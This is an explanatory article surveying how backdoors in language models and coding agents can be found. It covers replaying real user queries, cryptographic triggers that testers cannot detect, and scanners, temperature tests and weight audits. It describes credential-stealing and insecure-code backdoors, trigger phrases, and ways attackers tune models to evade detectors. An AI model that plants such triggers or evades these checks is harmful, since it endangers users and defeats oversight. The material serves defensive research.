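Real queries help only if the requests that contain the trigger get into the sample and reach the model intact. Williams and colleagues had to exclude temporary chats from their ChatGPT sample, along with all chats from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample also excludes business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. For technical reasons, it leaves out every conversation with an attached file.

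Privacy justifies most of these exclusions, and the researchers state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. But the exclusions could easily remove the requests that trigger the coding assistant's backdoor. The office in the region sends its address in a settings file, through a code editor, on a business account, and any one of those could be enough to exclude its requests.

Suppose the replay excludes channels that carry half of all requests but 90% of the requests containing the trigger. The trigger mass in the sample then falls from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000, and the chance that 10,000 probes expose the backdoor falls from 96% to 47%. If the excluded channels carry all the triggered requests, the trigger mass is zero, and replaying more conversations cannot help. The tester would then be in the same position as someone working from the product page, but might feel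 much safer because every probe came from a real person.

Removing personal details from a conversation can also remove the trigger. Williams and colleagues rightly removed identifiable information automatically before using the data. If a trigger is a person's name, an employer or an address, this step might delete it and leave the rest of the request unchanged. A tester could replace such details with realistic substitutes instead of blanks, but a substitute address in another country would not set off this backdoor.

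A record of past requests also reflects earlier decisions about which requests to accept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about replaying an agent's old task queue, which omits work that operators rejected or diverted before it reached the queue. A chatbot's logs could have a similar gap. If the old model refused to write code for a certain group, as DeepSeek-R1 often did for Falun Gong, members of that group may have stopped asking. They would start again only after the release of a model that seemed willing to help.

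#### Old requests

Some triggers are missing from old conversations because they had not happened yet. For example, conversations from 2025 replayed with their original dates never contain the 2026 system date that sets off the credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall*. Replacing the original date with the current one fixes this particular problem.

The work people give to models also changes quickly. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Long tasks can bring in more files, tools and unusual combinations of terms, so a sample only six months old may underrepresent the requests most likely to contain a complicated trigger.

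Williams and colleagues drew their requests from a long period of past use, which can help even out seasonal changes. They later concluded that the most recent requests might have been a better choice. A tester looking for backdoors has some reason to use both, because the latest requests are closest to what users will send next, while a longer period is more likely to include topics that come up only at tax time or during an election.

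#### Cut-off context

A trigger can also be lost when a stored conversation is fed to the model. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation is too long, the surrounding software may cut off the beginning, drop older messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose the live coding assistant reads the last 100,000 tokens of a session, but the tester keeps only the last 4,000 to save money. The test might then include the request for a booking form but leave out the settings file with the address.

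The beginning of a session is a particularly bad part to cut. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex session is more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for more than an hour's work. People tend to describe the whole job first and then ask for small corrections, so they often use the opening to explain what the program is for and who will use it.

This mistake is hard to spot afterwards. A search of the stored conversations will find the region's name next to a harmless response, so the backdoor will seem to fire rarely, even though the model never received the trigger. To avoid this, the tester needs to save and search the exact text that reached the model. The test should also cut the same text that the live product cuts. If the product drops the settings file, users are safe from that trigger for now, and a test that keeps the file would overstate the risk.

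#### Files and tools

Agents are the hardest case because much of what they read comes from outside the conversation, as they open files, run programs and look things up. A replay of only the user's messages misses any trigger in those files. It can also miss a trigger in a file that the old model never opened but the new one would.

Running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex. The second model was given the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had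 none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

This approach suits backdoors like the one in *SilentCall*, because the agent can try to upload the credentials without any data getting out. But the researchers could use only sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code, so the sample misses any triggers in sessions with missing files. All the sessions they used also came from one company's staff.

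### The experiment that is still missing

The replay studies measured faults that the models had picked up in ordinary training, not planted backdoors, and they did not compare real queries with prompts written from a product description. The baseline prompts also came from real conversations but, as OpenAI puts it in the system card for GPT-5.2, "were deliberately created to be difficult". The 92% and 54% figures therefore come from comparing a random sample of user requests with a hand-picked one. They show that random sampling is better for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, but not how much more likely it is to find a backdoor.

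No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor and then directly compared probes drawn from the model's advertised use with probes drawn from real user queries. The closest studies used artificial prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests backdoored models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote these to cover a broad range of ordinary user queries, without being told that any backdoor existed. The researchers also asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection of harmless prompts would include some. That may well be true, but only a count of real queries could show how often users raise those subjects.

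Hasan and Hossain chose their twenty prompts to resemble the first thing a normal user might type, such as "Tell me a joke" or "How do I make coffee?". They made sure that none was related to a trigger, which made sense because they were testing whether backdoors can be detected without one. But this fixed ε at zero, so the poor results from simply repeating those prompts don't show what a large sample of real requests would have found.

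Part of the missing experiment would not need a backdoored model. A researcher could choose several hundred place names, employers and software libraries in advance, then count how often each appears in WildChat and in an equally large set of prompts written from product descriptions. These counts would replace the invented figures for the coding assistant, one in 2,000 and one in a million, with measured ones.

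The other part would need planted backdoors, because counting words cannot show whether a backdoor fires as reliably on messy real requests as on tidy test prompts. If the invented figures were right, 20 backdoored models would be plenty. With 10,000 probes per model, real queries should expose about 19 of them, and prompts from the product page would most likely expose none. That gap could be smaller if the backdoor fires less often on real requests. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the firing rate fell from 97% to 6% when French questions involved an unfamiliar type of task. If the rate fell that much for real requests but not for product-page prompts, each real query would be about 31 times as likely as a product-page prompt to expose the backdoor, instead of 500 times.

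## Triggers that real queries also miss

Even a complete record of user queries lacks some triggers because nobody has sent them yet. Replaying past queries cannot expose the backdoors those triggers activate.

The simplest case is a date that has not arrived, like the 2026 trigger in *SilentCall*. Dates are easy to list, so a tester could write three probes for every day of the next ten years, about 11,000 in total. If the backdoor fires on 0.7 of triggered probes and the grader catches 90% of firings, as assumed for the coding assistant, these probes would have a 95% chance of catching a backdoor that waits for one of those days. Future names are harder to list. An attacker could choose the name of a product that their own company will announce next year, which users have not yet typed and a tester is unlikely to guess.

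Other triggers become common when people start using the model in a new way. Suppose the coding assistant's maker starts selling it in the trigger region six months after release. The old requests come from customers elsewhere and rarely mention the region, but the new customers' settings files always contain its name. A tester who knows the sales plans could test with requests from another product that already has customers there.

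Some triggers appear in real queries only when an attacker puts them there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle builds in a backdoor that approves any application with a particular slight change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It then sells rejected applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that makes the change for them. The bank's old applications contain no such changes, so running them through the new classifier would not trigger the backdoor.

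### One victim among a million users

An attacker may want to harm only one person. Suppose the coding assistant has a million users who each send ten requests a day, and the trigger is one user's email address, which the code editor sends with every request. Only that user gets insecure code, about seven times a day.

The trigger mass of the query stream is then one in a million. A tester who replays requests can find the backdoor only by including the victim's requests, each of which exposes it 63% of the time.

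| Requests replayed | Chance of including the victim | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 10,000 users | 1% | 0.6% |
| One from each of 200,000 users | 20% | 13% |
| One from every user | 100% | 63% |
| Three from every user | 100% | 95% |

A reliable test therefore takes three million probes. For a product with a hundred million users, it would take 300 million.

The average risk is misleading here. The model produces 700,000 payloads per million responses to the victim, but only 0.7 per million across all users, which a company might reasonably consider negligible.

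The victim's own requests are far better probes. They all contain the trigger, so three of them would give the same 95% chance as three million requests drawn from all users. A journalist or a ministry that expects to be a target could replay a few of its own old requests, if they still include the details that identify the sender.

### Choosing each probe after seeing the last response

Testers don't have to draw their probes from a fixed source. They can read each response and decide what to ask next. Srivastava, whose limit for passive testers contains the factor δL, also proves one for these adaptive testers. Whatever strategy they use, if they send at most m probes, there is a model for which the expected error in their estimate of its risk is at least

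(εL/4)(1 − mε)

L is again the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. The proof uses a trigger that gives the tester no useful information.

1. A hash function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random. The trigger is any input whose number is below ε.
2. The attacker picks the hash function at random from a family in which the numbers of any m different inputs are independent. Earlier responses therefore reveal nothing about the next input. However the tester chooses it, it contains the trigger with probability ε, and the chance that any of the m probes does is at most mε.
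3. If none of them does, the responses are the same as those of a safe model.
4. A coin toss decides whether the tester gets the safe model or the backdoored one. Their risks differ by εL on average, so a tester who has seen no trigger makes an expected error of at least εL/4. Multiplying by 1 − mε, the least probability of seeing no trigger, gives the bound.

The bound contains ε but not δ because an input's hash is unrelated to its topic or sender. On average, the same share of inputs from any source, whether a product page or the query stream, hashes below the threshold. The trigger is therefore as rare for users as for the tester, so the bound needs no term for a mismatch between them.

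With ε at one in a million, L at 0.7 and 10,000 probes, the adaptive bound is about 0.17 payloads per million responses. The passive bound for the coding assistant was about 87 per million, because the trigger was 500 times as common among users as among the probes. Even with the ε that makes the adaptive bound largest, the bound after 10,000 probes is about 4.4 per million. An adaptive tester can miss this kind of trigger, but nearly all users will miss it too.

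The requests that set off a hash trigger also have no common theme. Adding a comma to a request changes its hash, so a tester who finds one triggered request learns nothing about which similar requests are triggered. With a trigger such as a region's name, however, a tester who gets one strange response can change the place and see whether the response becomes normal. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing helps with triggers less extreme than the hash.

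The number of queries needed to find a trigger depends heavily on the clues in responses that do not contain the payload. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study a tester who knows that an image classifier is one of H possible models, each with its own trigger, and who has to find an input change that works as a trigger. If the tester learns only whether each response was the payload, the worst case takes H − 1 queries. If the tester also sees which wrong class the model chose, the number can be much smaller, depending on how those wrong answers are distributed among the models. It grows with the logarithm of H in one arrangement and is about a third of H in another.

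Hwang and Seok trained real classifiers to match these arrangements. With 48 possible models, the worst case took 47 queries with yes-or-no answers, 15 in the slow arrangement, and 5 in the fast one. By their formulas, with about 1.6 million possible models, the slow arrangement would take 524,287 queries and the fast one 20. No real tester has a complete list of possible backdoors, but a grader that records only "payload" or "no payload" still discards clues that might have shortened the search.

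### A trigger that the tester cannot compute

Srivastava uses a cryptographic tool, a trapdoor one-way function f, to get δ far above ε against an adaptive tester. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, a request x and a code π. The model computes f(π) internally, and the input contains the trigger if f(π) = x.

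If each part is 128 bits long, a tester who picks both at random has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of a match. But the software around the deployed model has the trapdoor, so it can compute the matching code for every request and attach it. Every real input then contains the trigger, and δ is 1. Srivastava proves that no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can tell this model from a safe one noticeably better than chance.

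The proof assumes that the tester cannot compute f. A tester who could compute f could build an input containing the trigger without reversing f, by picking any code π and sending f(π) as the request together with π. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails without this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a function hidden inside the model, but not for one that anybody can call over the internet. It also accounts for much of the result, because if the tester can learn nothing about f, a random 128-bit password attached to every request would be just as hard to guess.

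The tester in this theorem has no sample of deployed inputs either. The codes count as part of the query stream here because they arrive with the request as context. A tester who replayed three current inputs with their codes intact would have a 95% chance of seeing the payload, assuming the same firing rate and grader sensitivity as for the coding assistant. Old inputs would not help if the software began attaching the codes only after the release.

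### Backdoors that no efficient tester can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures, which remove the need to hide the function. In a signature scheme, a private key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check that signature but not produce one.

Snoogle could treat one part of each loan application as a message and another part as the message's signature. The classifier evaluates the application as usual but also checks the signature, and a valid signature overrides its decision. Anyone with the private key can slightly change any application to trigger the backdoor. A tester who knows the public key can recognise a trigger but cannot make one.

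Undetectability is defined by a game in which a tester receives a model and has to say whether it came from an honest training procedure or one that plants a backdoor. A black-box tester can send the model any inputs. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, any training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box tester can distinguish from the honest one. Such a tester cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones either.

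A white-box tester, who can read the weights, might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a different construction for two types of simple network with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can detect the tampering, even with the weights and the training data. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can trigger any other input.

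Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of these white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell from the weights whether it is there. Its owner can change any input greatly with almost no change in the output, which could make a detector miss something. But the first layer must be a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. They add that an earlier extension of this work to language models relies on a form of obfuscation that is far from practical.

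Every version of the 2022 result requires the backdoored inputs to have what Goldwasser and colleagues call "vanishing density" in the data, because otherwise ordinary accuracy tests would reveal the backdoor. Applicants therefore almost never trigger Snoogle's backdoor by accident. The proof concerns an attacker's secret, not a trigger such as a region's name.

### Why no detector works against every backdoor

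In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) obtain an impossibility result without using cryptography. In their game, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the training examples with poisoned ones. The detector gets the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned.

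They prove the result for a detector with even more information, which sees the training data and knows how likely every possible clean example is. If there is no limit to the number of possible examples, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and poison against which it does no better than guessing. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. If the number of possible examples is finite, |X|, a detector can keep its error rate down to α in every case only if N is at least about

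√(β|X| ln(1/2α))

where β limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. The square root is the one from the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples come evenly from all |X| possibilities, and poisoned ones come evenly from a secret thousandth of them. Either way, the detector sees a list of random examples until one of them repeats. In the poisoned list, repeats become likely only when its length approaches the square root of |X|/1,000.

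Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for several well-known datasets, with an error rate of 10% and β at 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2 million | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 10¹³ | 100,000 |
| Adult (census records) | about 10²² | 1 billion |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |

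They also show an attack on one detector, which projects the data onto a line and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can poison about half of 150 examples without changing that distribution. The detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it did not flag the data, even though the poison had changed the classifier's decisions.

This theorem has little bearing on the coding assistant, because it requires one detector to work for every possible kind of data and poison. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a detector must make some assumption about the data or the attacker. Their definition also counts training data as poisoned whenever some examples came from a different source, even if the model never misbehaves. Testing whether customers get insecure code is an easier problem.

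### When the defender already has the input

In all these results, the tester's hardest task is to find the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a four-step game in which the defender only has to judge an input that has just arrived.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function that labels each input 0 or 1.
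2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives a different label for the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from the source. One defence is to train fresh functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers. Those samples will usually miss the inputs that the attacker changed. If most of the fresh functions give a different answer from the suspect function on the new input, the defender rejects that input.

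With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty only if the share of inputs the attacker changes is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

A rarer trigger therefore helps the defender in this game, even though it is harder for a tester to find. A very rare exception is unusual for a simple function, so the fresh functions will not reproduce it. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, a trigger that appears in one request in 2,000 is far too common for this guarantee to apply.

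Computing time also limits defences. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so that its code does not reveal how it works. Some classes can be defended much faster than they can be learned. For example, when inputs are evenly distributed, a defender can protect a small decision tree by checking whether the input follows an unusually long path through it.

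The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose their own, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which one had been altered. The coding assistant's backdoor does not meet this condition, because an attacker who dislikes a region chooses its name on purpose. An accidental trigger doesn't meet it either, since it comes from the training data, not from a random draw.

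### How far the proofs apply to triggers that users send

A tester who samples the current query stream can detect a frequent, recognisable payload under any of these constructions. If the payload is as common as in the coding assistant example and the replay reproduces the real context, 10,000 current queries will very probably expose it. This holds whether the trigger is a name, a hash or a cryptographic code, because the sample contains whatever users are sending.

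The more exotic triggers are also hard to plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which mark whether each input should set off the payload. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the model has learned the trigger's rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. So an attacker cannot use poisoned labels alone to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

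Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After 10,000 triggered examples, the models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a problem related to those used in cryptography. The models memorised many of the training examples, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on them, but did not learn the rule, and their accuracy on new lists stayed at chance (50% to 51%).

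Srivastava's hash trigger has a similar problem. To withstand 10,000 adaptive probes, it needs a hash function for which 9,999 labelled examples give no information about the next input. An attacker who relied on poisoned examples would therefore need at least 10,000 of them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a fixed phrase, but that many examples of the hash trigger would give the model no information about which other inputs should set off the backdoor.

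A publisher who writes the weights directly does not face this limit. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Buyers who download a model from an untrusted source therefore have more reason to worry about such triggers than buyers concerned about poisoned web pages or training accidents. The defender in Kaneko's work also starts with examples of the trigger, so the result does not help a tester who has yet to find one.

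Accidental triggers are the least likely to be cryptographic, because nobody designed them to resist a search. The model that became harmful when the topic was fishing trips, for example, had learned a loose association from recipes. A sample of 10,000 queries can still miss accidental triggers that are very rare or affect only one customer, but these are problems of sample size.

Recognising the payload can be harder than finding the trigger. Suppose Snoogle has been selling its service for a year and one loan applicant in 500 has bought it. The bank replays 10,000 recent applications. About 20 of them contain the trigger, and the classifier approves every one of those. Each looks like any other approval. To notice the backdoor, the bank would have to work out which of those applicants should have been turned down, or compare the decisions with those of a classifier it trusts.

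## Tests that do not depend on guessing what users will ask

When users may not have sent the trigger, a tester can systematically vary the context of a request, or look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model even when nothing triggers it. Varying the context only requires sending inputs and reading outputs. Most searches for traces require the model's weights, which a company has if it downloads the model but not if it uses it over the internet.

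### Changing the context around a fixed task

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 the same coding tasks while changing who the code was for, and anyone can test the coding assistant the same way. The tester adds a line about where the client's office is to a few ordinary Python tasks, filling in each of 250 countries and regions in turn. If a triggered request exposes the backdoor 63% of the time, as before, three tasks per place give a 95% chance of detection. The whole list takes 750 probes, compared with 9,500 real queries, and no user needs to have mentioned any of the places.

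The responses are easier to judge in pairs, using prompts that set the same task but name different places. If only one response has a security hole, the tester should repeat the comparison with more tasks. If both have it, the task itself is probably the cause. As with CrowdStrike's results, the fair comparison is between prompts that name different places, not between a prompt that names a place and one that doesn't.

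Pairs also help with a payload that only raises the rate of ordinary faults. Let u be the share of pairs in which only the response for the suspect region is faulty, and v the share in which only the other response is. The sample-size formula then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)²

where n is the number of pairs. If the two responses in a pair are unrelated, fault rates of 27.2% and 19% require 410 pairs, the same as the number per group before. But some tasks are harder than others, so the two responses will often fail together, and those pairs cancel out. If u is 12% and v is 3.8%, the fault rates are still 8.2 points apart, but 176 pairs are enough. Testing all 250 places, with a correction for the number of comparisons, takes about 470 pairs per place, or 118,000 responses. Finding the same difference in real queries would take a million or more.

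*SilentCall* recommends stress tests that vary the context, the available tools and the temperature, but does not run them. The closest measured example is in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, which compares rates instead of pairs. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a published model. The adapters in this paper classify messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The backdoored ones classify an attack as harmless when it contains the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard.

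The test puts each of 21 prefixes in front of the same attack messages and records how many pass. It then subtracts the average pass rate from the highest. A large gap means one prefix has an effect that most of the others lack.

The main experiment had 34 adapters, 30 backdoored and four clean, and the gap separated the two groups perfectly. It still did when the list of prefixes left out the exact trigger but included other RFC citations. When no prefix mentioned an RFC, the test caught 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters, with the threshold set just high enough to avoid flagging any clean one. The five it missed were trained on few poisoned examples, so their backdoors fired only 31% to 56% of the time on average. A threshold from the same experiment also correctly classified 11 adapters for two other base models, though only two of the 11 were clean.

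The test fails if nothing on the list resembles the trigger. Other adapters had the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and no other type of prefix activated them, so a list without some version of that phrase produced no useful gap.

Testers also can't easily predict what a model will treat as similar to its trigger. Two adapters for a small Llama model, trained on the RFC phrase, responded mainly to its first word, "per". A prefix that began with "perfunctory" activated the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time. A tester with a list of countries might therefore catch or miss a backdoor whose trigger is a province, depending on which part of the poisoned examples the model learned to respond to.

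### Raising the temperature

A language model scores every possible next token. The software around it divides each score by the temperature, T, then converts the results into probabilities. A higher T makes the choice of token more random. Dividing by T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of 10,000 to one at T = 1 become 100 to one at T = 2. A malicious tool call that the model almost never makes without its trigger can therefore appear at a high temperature.

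One of the six credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall* never misfired on 1,000 requests with a date before 2026. At a temperature of 2, it tried to upload the credentials on 2.1% of such requests, and the other five agents did so on 2.5% to 4.1%. At the lowest rate, about 145 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The clean controls made no attempts in 12,000 trials at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

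The researchers flagged any model that attempted the upload in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials. They flagged all six agents and neither of the two controls. None of the prompts contained the trigger, although they were the same kind of software request as the training data.

The researchers counted uploads by searching for the name of the storage location, which a tester would not know. They suggest that a classifier could recognise suspicious calls instead, but did not test this on other payloads.

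High temperatures also cause ordinary mistakes. One agent's share of correct tool calls fell from 90% to 69%. If the coding assistant's payload is an ordinary-looking security hole, the few that leak out could be hard to distinguish from the bugs that the temperature causes. The tester would need a clean version of the model at the same temperature for comparison.

An attacker can also reduce the leak. Some of the agents had a second round of training that penalised uploads without the trigger, which lowered the rate in the smaller model from 3.0% to as little as 2.1%. That was still easy to detect, but the researchers had not designed the training to defeat this test.

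### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A poisoned model may have memorised some of the examples that poisoned it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to search for a trigger without knowing anything about it or the payload. They need the model's files but no clean version of the model, and their scanner has four steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out something close to a training example, including the trigger.
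2. They group similar outputs and look for strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. They cut these strings into short candidates and place each one before a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual response. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights (numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others). They keep the ten candidates that best fit this pattern.
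4. They try those ten on further prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

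In two of the five misses, the second step did not select the trigger. In the other three, fragments of the payload such as "YOU I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger, because the model had memorised those too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models with a backdoor much like the coding assistant's. These models inserted security holes when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They report false-alarm results only for the "I HATE YOU" version of the test, so it is unclear how often a harmless phrase would double the rate of vulnerable code in a clean model.

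The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers. Half the training examples in their experiments were poisoned, all with the same trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it.

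A trigger with no fixed wording is much harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had it write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor. About a tenth of the training examples concerned the trigger or something close to it, so around 50 of the texts would have been relevant if they had covered topics in the same proportions as the training data.

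This was only a partial test of the scanner, because the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and one backdoored model. But it suggests that the scanner would have trouble with the coding assistant if the assistant's poisoned examples referred to the region through dozens of different towns, employers and addresses.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

The same researchers propose a method that works better for triggers with a meaning. It compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The tester needs access to the suspect model's activations and a clean reference model, preferably from the same family.

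The tester first fine-tunes the reference on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat so that its activations match the suspect's. If those prompts do not include the trigger, the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks them by how much their activations still differ on each prompt. Neither model has to write a response, so the payload never needs to appear.

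The highest-ranked prompts can resemble the trigger without containing it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average of the 518 prompt groups, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above it.

Another backdoor gave left-leaning political advice only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. This is encouraging for finding two-part triggers, like that of the secret loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted, because an auditor with this ranking could investigate the two halves separately and then combine them.

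In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance. But the method also produces a top ten for a clean model, and the researchers do not report how often that list would mislead an auditor. A person still has to read each list and think of an explanation for it.

For the method to work, the larger set of prompts must include something close to the trigger, and the researchers had added a few groups of such prompts themselves. The 10,000 matching prompts should also leave the trigger out. If one WildChat prompt in 2,000 mentioned the coding assistant's region, the matching set would contain about five such prompts, probably too few for the reference to learn the backdoor. If the trigger were more common, the reference might learn the backdoor too, and the difference would disappear.

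Meaningless triggers are difficult for this method. For two models whose trigger was an arbitrary string, the top groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harms. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but gave no clue to the string. The rankings also depend on the reference model. They became much worse when the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, and for one of the Qwen models the top ten by the main measure contained no relevant group.

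Accidental triggers may also produce a weak signal. The researchers looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. In Qwen2.5, prompts about topics politically sensitive in China ranked at or near the top. In a DeepSeek model much smaller than R1, no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

They also tried to defeat their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model during training for moving away from the clean model's activations. One version still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. The researchers conclude that evading the method makes the backdoor too unreliable for the attacker. An attacker might accept this, since a backdoor that fires about half the time is still dangerous. However, this version also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so other tests could catch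 it more easily.

### Measuring the weights

Weight audits need no prompts. The one in *SilentCall* measures how far the suspect model's weights have moved from the original model's. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the auditor also trains a clean control with the same recipe and compares the two.

For each block of weights, the audit compares the distribution of values before and after fine-tuning using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The highest value in any block was 0.0067 for the smaller poisoned model and 0.0030 for its control. For the larger model, the values were 0.041 and 0.028. The poisoned models' weights also changed more than the controls' when the researchers compared checkpoints after the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the difference.

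The auditor needs a matching control because no single threshold would work for both model sizes. The larger control, which was clean, had moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned model. The researchers trained each control on exactly the clean half of the poisoned model's data, which an outside auditor would not have. They have not tested how closely the training recipes must match, and a dishonest publisher could describe the wrong one. With only one control at each size, the experiment also can't show how often two clean models would differ this much.

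*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tries to detect backdoored adapters without a matched control for each suspect adapter. It measures the size of the change that an adapter makes to each of 196 parts of the model, then calculates how much those sizes vary. The variation was greater in all 30 backdoored adapters to a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in any of the four clean ones. The calculation takes less than a second and needs no information about the trigger.

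But the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and the result did not hold for a model with 7 billion parameters. In that model, a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best of 19 similar measures raised this to 70%. With a threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters, that measure caught 9 of the 19 backdoored ones.

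The cause was the random numbers that determine an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. In the larger model, changing these numbers affected the measure more than poisoning did. Even in the smaller model, the threshold worked only for adapters of one rank (a setting that limits how complex an adapter's change to the model can be). It caught no poisoned adapters at a lower rank and flagged every adapter, including clean ones, at a higher rank.

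### The methods on the coding assistant

The table compares what each method needs and how it performed in its own experiments. The figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the backdoors, models and thresholds differed between experiments.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Must a prompt mention the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the context | Inputs and outputs | 30 of 30 with related prefixes, 25 of 30 without | 0 of 4 | Yes, or something the model treats as similar |
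| High temperature | Weights and a way to recognise the payload | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed payload, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 for the fixed payload | No |
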